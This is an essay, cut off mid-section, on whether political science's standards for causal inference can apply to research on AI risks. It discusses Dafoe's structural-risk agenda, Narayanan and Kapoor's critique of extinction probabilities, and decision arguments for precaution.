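# Empirical Political Science and the Study of Future AI Risks: A Dispute over Method

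## What political scientists ask of evidence and what AI risk research asks about

AI governance is the study of how governments, firms and international bodies can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Political scientists began to move into the field around 2016, after their discipline had spent some twenty years tightening its standards for claims about cause and effect. Those standards suit past events, such as elections and wars, but research on AI risk often concerns events that have not happened. A typical example is a race between two states to build an AI system powerful enough to upset the balance of power between them. Researchers disagree about how far the discipline's standards can apply to such research, and what should replace them where they cannot.

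### Causal effects and identification

Suppose a campaign group posts a card to a voter, warning her that her neighbours will learn whether she voted. Y(1) is whether she votes if the card arrives, and Y(0) is whether she votes if it does not. These are her two potential outcomes, and the card's effect on her is the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0). She cannot both receive the card and not receive it, so nobody can observe both outcomes, and nobody can measure the effect on any single voter.

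The average effect over many voters, however, can be estimated if a lottery decides who gets a card. Whether a person gets one then has nothing to do with how inclined they already were to vote. In symbols, the pair Y(1), Y(0) is independent of A, where A records who received the card. Turnout among people without cards can therefore be used to estimate what turnout among people with cards would have been without them, and the difference in turnout between the groups estimates the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Political scientists have run such experiments and found that these postcards raise turnout.

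Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, give the usual definition of causal identification, under which an effect is identified if an analyst could deduce it from an infinite amount of data and a set of stated assumptions. The condition of infinite data separates identification from sample size. If the campaign group had sent its cards only to people it thought likely to vote, sending a million more cards in the same way would not have revealed their effect.

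Much then depends on where the assumptions come from. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen et al., 2026) sorts causal studies into two kinds. A design-based study relies on how units came to receive the treatment, whether through a lottery, an institutional rule or a threshold. Close elections are a standard case. A candidate who wins by a handful of votes probably resembles one who loses by a handful, so comparing the two can isolate the effect of holding office. A model-based study relies on the form of a statistical model. A researcher who wants to know whether democracy prevents war might regress the outbreak of war on regime type, controlling for wealth, trade and distance. The coefficient on democracy has a causal meaning only if those controls are the right ones and enter the equation in the right way. Some methods mix the two. Difference-in-differences,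 for instance, compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not, assuming that both would have moved in parallel without it.

The movement towards design-based work, known as the credibility revolution, began in applied microeconomics in the early 1990s. Work on programme evaluation in the 1980s had already found that ordinary statistical adjustment could give answers far from those of a randomised experiment. Political science followed with some lag, partly through field experiments on voting. Torreblanca and colleagues decline to rank the two approaches, since either can rest on defensible or bad assumptions. They also report a complaint from critics that researchers who favour questions where they can identify causal effects may neglect large historical processes, such as democratisation and state formation, which are hard to study using lotteries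 or thresholds. This complaint bears directly on AI, because a race for a decisive technology looks much more like state formation than like a treatment in a voting experiment.

### Validity, and the problem of few cases

A study has internal validity if its causal conclusion holds for the cases it examined. It has external validity if the conclusion also holds for other people, places, times or treatments. Esterling and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented research group that tests postcards sent to people called for jury service. In Riverside County, California, a card that threatens fines or imprisonment raises attendance by 10 per cent over a plain reminder. The group runs the same experiment in neighbouring Orange County, which is richer, and finds no effect. Both experiments are well conducted, but the general claim "enforcement messages cause juror turnout" is wrong,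 at least as stated.

Esterling and colleagues argue more broadly that any general causal claim has the form "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the surrounding conditions, and that each part can be wrong. The link may be spurious. The researchers may have misidentified the cause (perhaps the threatening card worked because it was longer) or the effect. The conditions may also be narrower than they thought. Randomisation protects only against a spurious link, and the rest depends on theory and knowledge of the setting. Esterling and colleagues note that even Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, two leading advocates of the credibility revolution, call claims about what the cause was, and under what conditions it operates, "speculative". Critics of AI risk research use the same word. Both generalising from an experiment and forecasting about AI rely on assumptions, though the forecast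 relies on them much more.

Political scientists call the difficulty of learning from few cases the small-N problem, where N is the number of cases. Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, described an extreme instance in 2017 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Small wars are common enough to provide a respectable data set, but most war deaths come from the two world wars, so research aimed at reducing the harm of war has only two cases of the kind that matters most. There are no cases of still larger wars, which might kill hundreds of millions. Dafoe extended the observed pattern, which is close to a power law (a distribution in which very large events are rare but not vanishingly so), and concluded that most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. This model-based inference holds only if the curve keeps its shape beyond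 the largest war yet observed. Some of his colleagues thought it did not, because they believed democracy, trade and nuclear weapons had made war between great powers obsolete.

### From the study of war to the study of AI

Allan Dafoe was familiar with the credibility revolution before he began working on AI. The host who introduced that 2017 talk credited him with new methods for transparent and credible causal inference, as well as work on reputation and honour as motives for war. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the future of AI had interested him since he was an undergraduate and that he had planned to take it up once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time, because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from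 the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Dafoe contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and by 2018 he was directing a Center for the Governance of AI there, with almost a dozen people.

Dafoe had begun to map the subject before he left Yale. The abstract of a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*) already divides it into three parts and warns that solutions are needed by an unknown and possibly near deadline. The full version, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), followed in August 2018 and compares the three parts to aspects of building a city. Work on the technical landscape, which covers what AI systems may be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make them safe, is like studying materials, such as the price and strength of steel. AI politics, which involves firms, publics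 and states, is like the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance, meaning the institutions that everyone would build if they could cooperate, is like the master plan.

The agenda's central term is transformative AI, meaning AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Dafoe deliberately set the threshold well above the reorganisation of an industry, but did not require change on the scale of the industrial revolution. He expected the study of AI politics to draw on mathematical and informal theory, case studies, close contact with the people involved, statistics and scenario planning. He also suggested using surveys built around scenarios to anticipate public opinion. Political scientists use all these methods, but the agenda gives design-based methods no special standing. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that colleagues he consulted mostly thought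 the project worthwhile, but saw that it was an awkward fit with the methods some of them preferred.

### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) explained why a scholar of war might have something to add to a subject that seems to belong to engineers, and its answer has shaped the field since. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. He and Dafoe observed that most writers sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one agent who would have prevented it by acting better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed looking further back, at the incentives and competitive pressures that make harm likely whoever takes the last step. They compared the task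 to explaining an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever triggered the slide.

One of their examples is the First World War. On a well-known interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it, because interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians have studied this documented case for a century and, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, still disagree about how much the railways mattered as a structural cause.

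The other example, which concerns AI itself, is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A new chief executive was reportedly considering cuts to their unit at the time, and a better vision system would not have removed that pressure.

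The two cases show influence in opposite directions. Technology can change the situation states or firms face, as the railways may have done. AI might do the same to nuclear deterrence if it helped one state find another's hidden missiles and so tempted both to strike early in a crisis. Existing competition can also shape how people build and use the technology, as at Uber. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post Whittlestone co-wrote, warns against treating structure as a third category beside accident and misuse. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". One can ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk and how much changing them would help.

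The structural view leads to international relations because no authority stands above states that can change their incentives, as legislatures, regulators and courts can for firms inside a country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would go down the path of autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it at a disadvantage in speed. A government can recognise a danger and still feel unable to hold back alone. Scholars of international relations have studied this predicament for decades, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for social scientists and historians to join the engineers. However, the structural view also gives researchers less evidence to work with, because they can compare many engineers and malicious users but have only one international system to study.

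### Two questions about the same rivalry

A researcher studying competition over AI between the United States and China might ask whether reading about a rival's AI programme raises public support for spending at home. The researcher might also ask whether two states that were both close to transformative AI would cut back their safety work.

A survey experiment can answer the question about spending. The researcher gives a text about the rival to randomly chosen respondents and compares their answers with those of respondents who read nothing. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published by GovAI, Dafoe's Oxford centre, reports a similar experiment with about 2,000 Americans. GovAI's *Appendix B* confirms that each was equally likely to be assigned to any group. One group read a nationalist argument for investing heavily to stay ahead of China. Another read that an arms race could raise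 the risk of catastrophic war, a third read a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no article. The nationalist argument barely changed opinion, while the plain warning about an arms race reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The texts do not appear to have driven people out of the sample, since GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that between 12 and 14 per cent of each group gave no opinion on military investment.

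Even this experiment does not fully fit the question. Everyone, including the control group, first read that an AI arms race was beginning and that both countries were investing billions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra argument on people who have just heard about the rival, not the effect of hearing about the rival. A later Gallup poll used wording closer to the question. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53 per cent did so if another country was building them. Axios mentions no random assignment, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the influence of one question on answers to the next. These are ordinary defects, and a researcher with a modest budget could repair them by randomising whether respondents hear about the rival at all. The findings would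 still be narrow because, as Torreblanca and colleagues point out, survey experiments manipulate information and usually record short-term shifts in attitude, which may differ from what voters or governments do.

Researchers cannot make the same repair for the question about safety work. Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains that come from being ahead. A state in such a race has reason to give up other things it values, including safety, for a better chance of winning, and it may release a powerful system with less caution than it would otherwise think wise. The argument is plausible, but testing it through research design would require comparable units, and there are hardly any. Very few states could lead in transformative AI, and they differ in regime, wealth and alliances, so none is a good stand-in for another. Even if the United States and China are already in this race,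 researchers have only one pair to observe.

The researcher would also need the treatment to vary, so that some states were near transformative AI with a rival close behind and others were equally near with no rival in sight. Nobody can assign states to those conditions, and no lottery or threshold has done so. Dafoe asks whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and answering that would take a set of AI races with different margins. Nobody has yet seen how much safety work a state does at the decisive stage, so both potential outcomes are missing, whereas with the postcard only one was missing for each voter. In the notation of Esterling and colleagues, the claim concerns a γ that has no completed instance. Dafoe made much the same point about machine intelligence in general when he told Wiblin and Harris that we have no other civilisations from which to estimate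 its timing.

Evidence can still bear on the question, but only through an analogy that someone has to defend. Engineers at Uber cut a safety feature under competitive pressure. Whether a government would do the same with far more at stake, possibly including its own survival, is a question of external validity, and more detail about Uber will not answer it.

Political scientists disagree about what to do in such a position. Torreblanca and colleagues describe the credibility revolution as internally contested. Pepinsky (2025), in *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, welcomed an earlier version of their paper, then examined its implicit idea of how to measure the movement's influence. *Theory before method* (2026), an article in the *International Political Science Review*, objects to the turn towards causal identification itself, arguing that it pushes qualitative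 and observational work to the margins.

These disagreements have led to three positions on AI risk. Empiricists want claims about AI risk to meet the discipline's usual standards, with documented cases and explicit assumptions, before those claims guide policy. Defenders of forward-looking research argue that some risks are too serious to put off studying until there is data, so they use scenarios, forecasts, formal models and historical analogy. Pluralists choose methods to suit the question and look for conclusions that several imperfect kinds of evidence support.

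## The case for holding AI risk claims to empirical standards

Empiricists take much of their caution from their own discipline's history. Regressions that compare whole countries, such as those used to test whether democracy prevents war, routinely give unstable results. Seawright (2011) notes that equally plausible models disagree about the relationships that matter most. John Huber described a related weakness in The Monkey Cage's *Is theory getting lost in the “identification revolution”?* (2013). These regressions usually cannot reveal the direction of causation, so a link between democracy and peace might arise because peaceful countries find it easier to become democratic. Huber welcomed the move towards causal identification, though he shared the worry about which questions it leads researchers to neglect.

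### Broad claims and the comparisons behind them

Cyrus Samii, a political scientist at New York University, defended the new standards in 2016 under the name causal empiricism. Munger, in *Knowledge Decays*, cites him for contrasting regressions that aim to describe global phenomena with designs that give a valid estimate for one time, place and population. Aronow and Samii (2015), in *Effect estimates are almost always “local.” So what?*, respond to the concern that such designs are too narrow to be useful. They acknowledge that a study of close elections measures an effect only near the cutoff, and that experimenters may work in unusually permissive places, but argue that ordinary regression has the same limitation, only less visibly.

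A regression with controls gives the most weight to cases whose treatment the controls predict badly. In an invented example, a researcher controls for wealth while studying 100 rich states, 95 of them democracies, and 100 poor states, 50 of them democracies. Democracy lowers the chance of war by 10 percentage points in the rich states and by 2 points in the poor ones, so the average effect across all 200 is 6 points. The regression weights each group by its size times p(1 − p), where p is the share of democracies in it. The rich states get a weight of 100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and the poor states 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. Poor states therefore get 84 per cent of the total weight, and the estimated effect is about 3.3 points. The data cover every state, but the estimate mostly describes poor ones, so a causal empiricist would prefer a local estimate whose limits are clear to everyone.

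Samii (2023), in *Methodologies for “Political Science as Problem Solving”*, turned this outlook into a plan for research on real-world problems. Researchers first use description to establish that a problem exists and how serious it is. They then look for the mechanisms that sustain it, prioritising those that someone could change. Finally, they test an intervention, ideally in a randomised trial. Samii stresses throughout that the work has to persuade sceptics, because researchers are in effect asking other people for attention and resources.

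Samii does not discuss AI, but his plan implies that anyone who warns of an AI race would need to document firms or states cutting safety work, then show that competition caused the cuts, and then test something that might relieve the pressure, such as mutual inspection. The record so far consists of a few cases like the Uber crash.

The plan also allows for cases where experiments are impossible. Samii concedes that nobody can run a conventional trial on the design of peace settlements after civil wars, and that researchers must then combine indirect evidence, such as laboratory experiments, with more elaborate theory and close attention to individual cases. An AI race poses the same problem. Curini and Damonte (2021), in *Capturing Causation in Political Science*, also accept thought experiments and formal models where there is no empirical basis, though only after experiments, quasi-experiments,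 comparisons and case studies. Empiricists can therefore reasonably ask people who make claims about AI risk to show what their claims are based on, and to claim no more than that basis supports.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply this standard to the probabilities that people in AI safety assign to human extinction. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that a government that restricts people's freedom should give reasons they can examine, and that a number without a method behind it is not such a reason. A ban on the open release of AI models, for instance, would burden people who may reasonably doubt the risk. They accept extinction forecasts as an academic activity and object only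 to their use in public policy. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement, and all three fail for extinction from AI.

Estimating a risk by induction requires a reference class of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and although the choice of "similar" is partly intuition, a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent. Political events are harder to classify. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015, could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction through AI is far more unusual than such events. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction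 of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

The same objection rules out reassuring numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that a calculation based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction. That figure would describe current AI, but the worry is about systems that do not yet exist.

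Deduction can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls with size and extrapolate to impacts larger than any yet observed. Researchers can then use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Dafoe extends the curve of war deaths in a similar way, but governments, unlike asteroids, can change their behaviour after a war. AI progress also depends on people who can change their behaviour, including researchers, firms and regulators. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if it is correct, it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control.

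Only personal judgement remains, and people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, because earlier research found that subject experts forecast worse. But they doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction.

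Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record could not expose someone who exaggerates very small risks. Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it, but G never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and luck on the other events outweighs the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if F and G forecast separate sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F scored better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than an ordinary forecaster makes.

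The logarithmic rule also gives forecasters a reason to err toward high estimates, because assigning zero probability to an event that then happens incurs an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect selection bias as well, since people worried about AI may be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. These arguments show how the estimates could be too high without anyone noticing, but they do not establish that the estimates are too high, or by how much.

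### How a chain of judgements behaves

Part of the disagreement comes from how probabilities combine. A warning about an AI race might have six steps: transformative AI becomes feasible, two states approach it at about the same time, each believes that getting there first will be decisive, both cut their safety work, a system fails as a result, and nobody contains the failure. The probability of the whole chain is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps have occurred.

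If one analyst assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of six steps and another assigns 0.6, their final answers are 0.26 and 0.05. They agree that each step is more likely than not, yet their answers differ more than fivefold. The eightfold gap between the medians in the forecasting tournament need not reflect a much larger disagreement about each step. Over six equal steps, a final answer of 3 per cent corresponds to about 0.56 per step, and 0.38 per cent to about 0.40. A government could not determine from any body of data which of those figures is right for a step such as "both states cut their safety work".

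This sensitivity does not favour low estimates. Someone who considers the two analysts equally credible should average their answers, which gives 0.15, whereas putting 0.7 into every step gives only 0.12, so uncertainty about the inputs raises the estimate. A single chain also omits other routes to the same outcome, and a second, independent route with a probability of 0.26 would bring the total to about 0.46. Splitting a chain into more steps can push its result towards zero if the analyst forgets that each later step should become likelier once the earlier ones have happened.

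In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI using a chain of conditional probabilities whose uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate was about 1.6 per cent, but Bates preferred the looser statement that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. That statement better reflects what such a model can deliver, though the model's inputs are still judgements.

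### Slow diffusion as the alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Methods may improve quickly, but there are separate limits on how fast products can be developed and organisations can change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic and social transformation to take decades.

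They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is one reason newer techniques have been slow to spread. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

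Ordinary use of a technology also spreads slowly when measured by how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding treats diffusion as central to how technology shifts power between states.

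Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion about races from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, partly from the same example, Uber's self-driving unit. They accept that competition has often led companies to neglect safety, as in American meatpacking and steamboats, but say that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs. In self-driving cars, they find that safety and commercial success went together. Waymo was cautious and led the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Uber to show how competition erodes safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show that careless companies do worse in the market, since Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell the unit.

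Both readings may be right, since Uber could have cut corners under pressure and then suffered for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal, but their evidence is four companies that differed in many other ways. An empiricist referee would not accept a causal claim on that basis in a study of war. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect no straightforward race between countries, because the harm from badly regulated AI falls mainly on the country that tolerates it. But their analysis excludes military AI, where states have the most reason to trade safety for a lead.

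### Farrell's different question

Political scientists can also start from what they already know well. In *AI as Governance* (*Annual Review of Political Science*, 2025), Farrell remarks that his colleagues have said little about AI. He suspects that they are put off by its technical complexity and by debates about whether machines will imitate, outstrip or replace human intelligence. He would start instead with markets, bureaucracy and democracy, which all make complicated human relations manageable but lose some information in the process. Scholars could then ask how AI's ability to classify information on a large scale affects each of them, and whether AI is itself becoming a form of governance, with its own ways of representing and coordinating people.

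Farrell's programme gives empirical researchers something to observe. If a welfare office adopts an AI system to sort claims, a researcher can compare its decisions before and after, or compare them with those of offices that adopted the system later. The programme does not require causal identification, and some of its questions are conceptual. Farrell has since criticised the alternative more sharply. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) write of "speculative non-fiction about AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which treats AI as something that will dissolve human institutions altogether.

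The complaint that claims about AI risk lack empirical support has force against writers who predict the end of bureaucracy without knowing how bureaucracies work. It is weaker against the structural view of risk, since Dafoe also starts from institutions and incentives. Even a complete understanding of AI in welfare offices would not let us predict what two governments would do on the verge of a decisive military technology.

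### Uncertainty on both sides

The absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety. We should expect a clean record whether AI will never be able to cause a catastrophe or the danger begins only with systems more capable than any yet built. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of existential risk, it may be too late. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines a risk as speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, the asteroid YR4 appeared to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent, in the same category, so their label is a reason to investigate it.

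Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice goes further than their doubts about probability allow. They wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They had recommended policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and he thought policies should also do good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their advice by arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable principle of liberal politics, but no data support it, and someone who fears an irreversible disaster could reasonably put the burden elsewhere.

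Others accept that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk and still want to use expert judgement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks subjective assessment may be the best evidence available, but recommends ways of expressing uncertainty besides a single probability. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that stated probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress. Such checking works for milestones that arrive within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think worth forecasting, but it cannot work for extinction.

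The prediction that change will take decades is also a forecast, and it relies on comparing AI with electricity, computers and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay in reply, argues that gradual effects would not prove AI continuous with past technologies, because a slow transformation can still be of a new kind. The adoption figures date from August 2024, so they cannot describe present use. Slow uptake in hospitals and factories would also not protect against a system that did harm while its developer was still testing it. The diffusion forecast has the advantage that people can check it sooner, by measuring hours of use or changes in how firms work. Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that could count against them if they fail. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act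 against their own interests.

They have since clarified their position more than changed it. In a guide published in September 2025 in AI as Normal Technology, they described their core thesis as the very weak claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape them. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. They also said that if their view was wrong, it would probably be wrong wholesale. A new technical breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, they argued, because it concerns impact and not capability. This makes it more important to measure impact well.

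In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but not their view of the risks. They wrote that the two arguments are separate. An attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They still prefer better defences to limits on what companies may release. They accept that governments may sometimes act on harms that have not yet occurred, but say that such action needs a stronger justification, especially where less restrictive measures could address the same risk.

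## The case for studying AI risks before there are data

Defenders of forward-looking research agree with the empiricists that the data are missing, but do not see this as a reason to wait. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that it is hard to be quantitative about the future and hard to run experiments on it. Anyone who is honest about this uncertainty, he said, has to stay open to many possibilities and will struggle to reach firm conclusions. He still thought social scientists should let the question, rather than the method, guide their research, and should look where they think the answer is, even if it is easier to look elsewhere.

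### Choosing the question before the method

Dafoe worried that researchers can let a preferred method change their question without noticing. Someone who insists on random assignment will end up studying how Americans react to an article about an arms race rather than whether governments in such a race would cut safety work.

Good data can also mislead when a technology changes quickly. Dafoe's example was the Atari game Frostbite. From 2013 until the middle of 2015, AI programs could barely play it, and anyone who extended the trend might have expected human-level play between 2050 and 2100. By the end of 2015, researchers had published systems that played better than people. Applying a standard method to a documented series can therefore give an answer that is wrong by decades, though progress in some other games was steadier, so the example does not discredit extrapolation in general.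 For machine intelligence as a whole, there is no series to extrapolate, since we have no other civilisations to observe.

Much of the early work therefore consisted of identifying the questions. Carrick Flynn, Dafoe's colleague at the Center for the Governance of AI, called this "disentangling" research. A researcher takes a vague worry and breaks it into parts until some of them are questions that other people can work on.

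Dafoe distinguished two meanings of the phrase "AI arms race." Some people who used it meant companies competing for engineers, which is not a military matter. Others meant states arming because each believes the other regards AI as decisive. This second kind of race can begin from a misunderstanding. Vladimir Putin's statement that whoever leads in AI will rule the world alarmed national security experts in many countries, but Dafoe traced it to an apparently offhand comment at a televised event where Putin was praising students' science projects. Putin had added that Russia would share its AI with the world. A researcher who separates the two meanings can study the first with hiring data and the second with government documents and interviews.

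In 2018 Dafoe considered disentangling, or working out what to ask, the field's highest priority, though he admitted it was hard to do at scale. He also thought this work had already produced enough well-defined questions for ordinary research, including case studies of international control over dangerous technologies, economic models of races, and studies of public opinion. On this view, researchers can return to familiar methods once the questions are clear.

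In his later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe describes a similar development in AI safety, where scholars began with thought experiments about superintelligence and then built empirical research programmes that start from existing systems. He asks readers to treat his own claims about AI's effects as hypotheses. The AI safety precedent is encouraging, but it is a single case, and people easily forget speculative programmes that led nowhere.

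The image of the keys also omits the problem of judging the research. A person groping in the dark knows when he has found his keys, but a researcher who writes a scenario about a crisis in 2035 cannot know whether it was right until 2035 at the earliest. Forward-looking research therefore needs some other way to tell good work from bad.

### When a rough estimate is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Defenders can reply that many decisions do not need a reliable number. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 100. If the probability of the loss is p, the precaution saves 100 × p on average, so it is worth taking whenever p is above 1 per cent. An estimate that p lies between 5 and 40 per cent is very poor, but every value in that range is above the threshold. Someone confident that p is below one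 in a thousand can decline the precaution just as easily. If the precaution would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 2 per cent.

A government that calls the probability unknowable must still decide whether to pay for the precaution. If it doesn't pay, it acts as it would if it believed p was below the threshold. Dafoe offered a looser version of this argument to people who thought transformative AI was many decades away. He recommended a portfolio of policy investments, with some research and policy effort for any large risk that nobody can confidently rule out. In one survey, AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence roughly a 10 per cent chance within ten years. Dafoe did not regard them as authoritative forecasters, but he thought their estimate was enough reason to take the possibility seriously.

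The argument does not settle whether to take a precaution when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median estimate was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. If those were the estimates for the precaution above, it would save 3 units on the experts' figure and 0.38 on the superforecasters', against a cost of 1. It would be worth taking only if the experts' figure received more than about 24 per cent of the weight. The decision then depends on whom to trust, which the two sides dispute.

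In that position, research can be worth paying for. If the two figures are equally likely to be right, acting at once brings an average net gain of 0.69 units. If research could first reveal which figure was right, the government would act only when the risk was 3 per cent, and the average gain would rise to 1 unit. The government should therefore pay up to 0.31 units for the answer, nearly a third of the cost of the precaution. This argument applies only to research that could tell the two figures apart.

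A different problem is that almost any scenario with a large enough loss would justify the precaution. If the loss is a million units, the probability needed to justify the precaution falls to one in a million, and no track record could show that a forecaster had overstated a risk that small.

The precaution may also do harm. Suppose it has a probability q of causing a loss of 100. It is now worth taking only if p exceeds q by more than 1 percentage point. With p at 3 per cent and q at 2.5 per cent, it loses half a unit on average, even though p is three times the original threshold. The government has to compare two poorly known probabilities, so a rough estimate of p alone is no longer enough to decide.

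Precautions against AI risks could realistically backfire. A state might build up military AI as a precaution against falling behind, and its rival might respond by taking more risks. Dafoe warned that merely talking about an arms race can make one more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development would increase existential risk. The decision argument is therefore strongest for precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to backfire. Research usually meets these conditions, but a ban on releasing AI models may not.

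### Breaking a causal chain into parameters

Scenario researchers show the steps behind their estimates so that others can inspect them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) took this approach in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which questions why researchers who study AI and war concentrate on war between great powers. Their null hypothesis was that other conflicts, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, contribute much less to catastrophic risk than great-power wars do. Their alternative was that the contribution of these conflicts comes within a factor of ten of that of great-power wars.

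They began by writing out how a smaller conflict could lead to a catastrophe. One route runs through proxy war. Two great powers back opposite sides, their forces or commitments become entangled, and they end up fighting each other. They then turned this route into a product:

rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposite sides × chance that this escalates × (1 − chance that someone defuses it)

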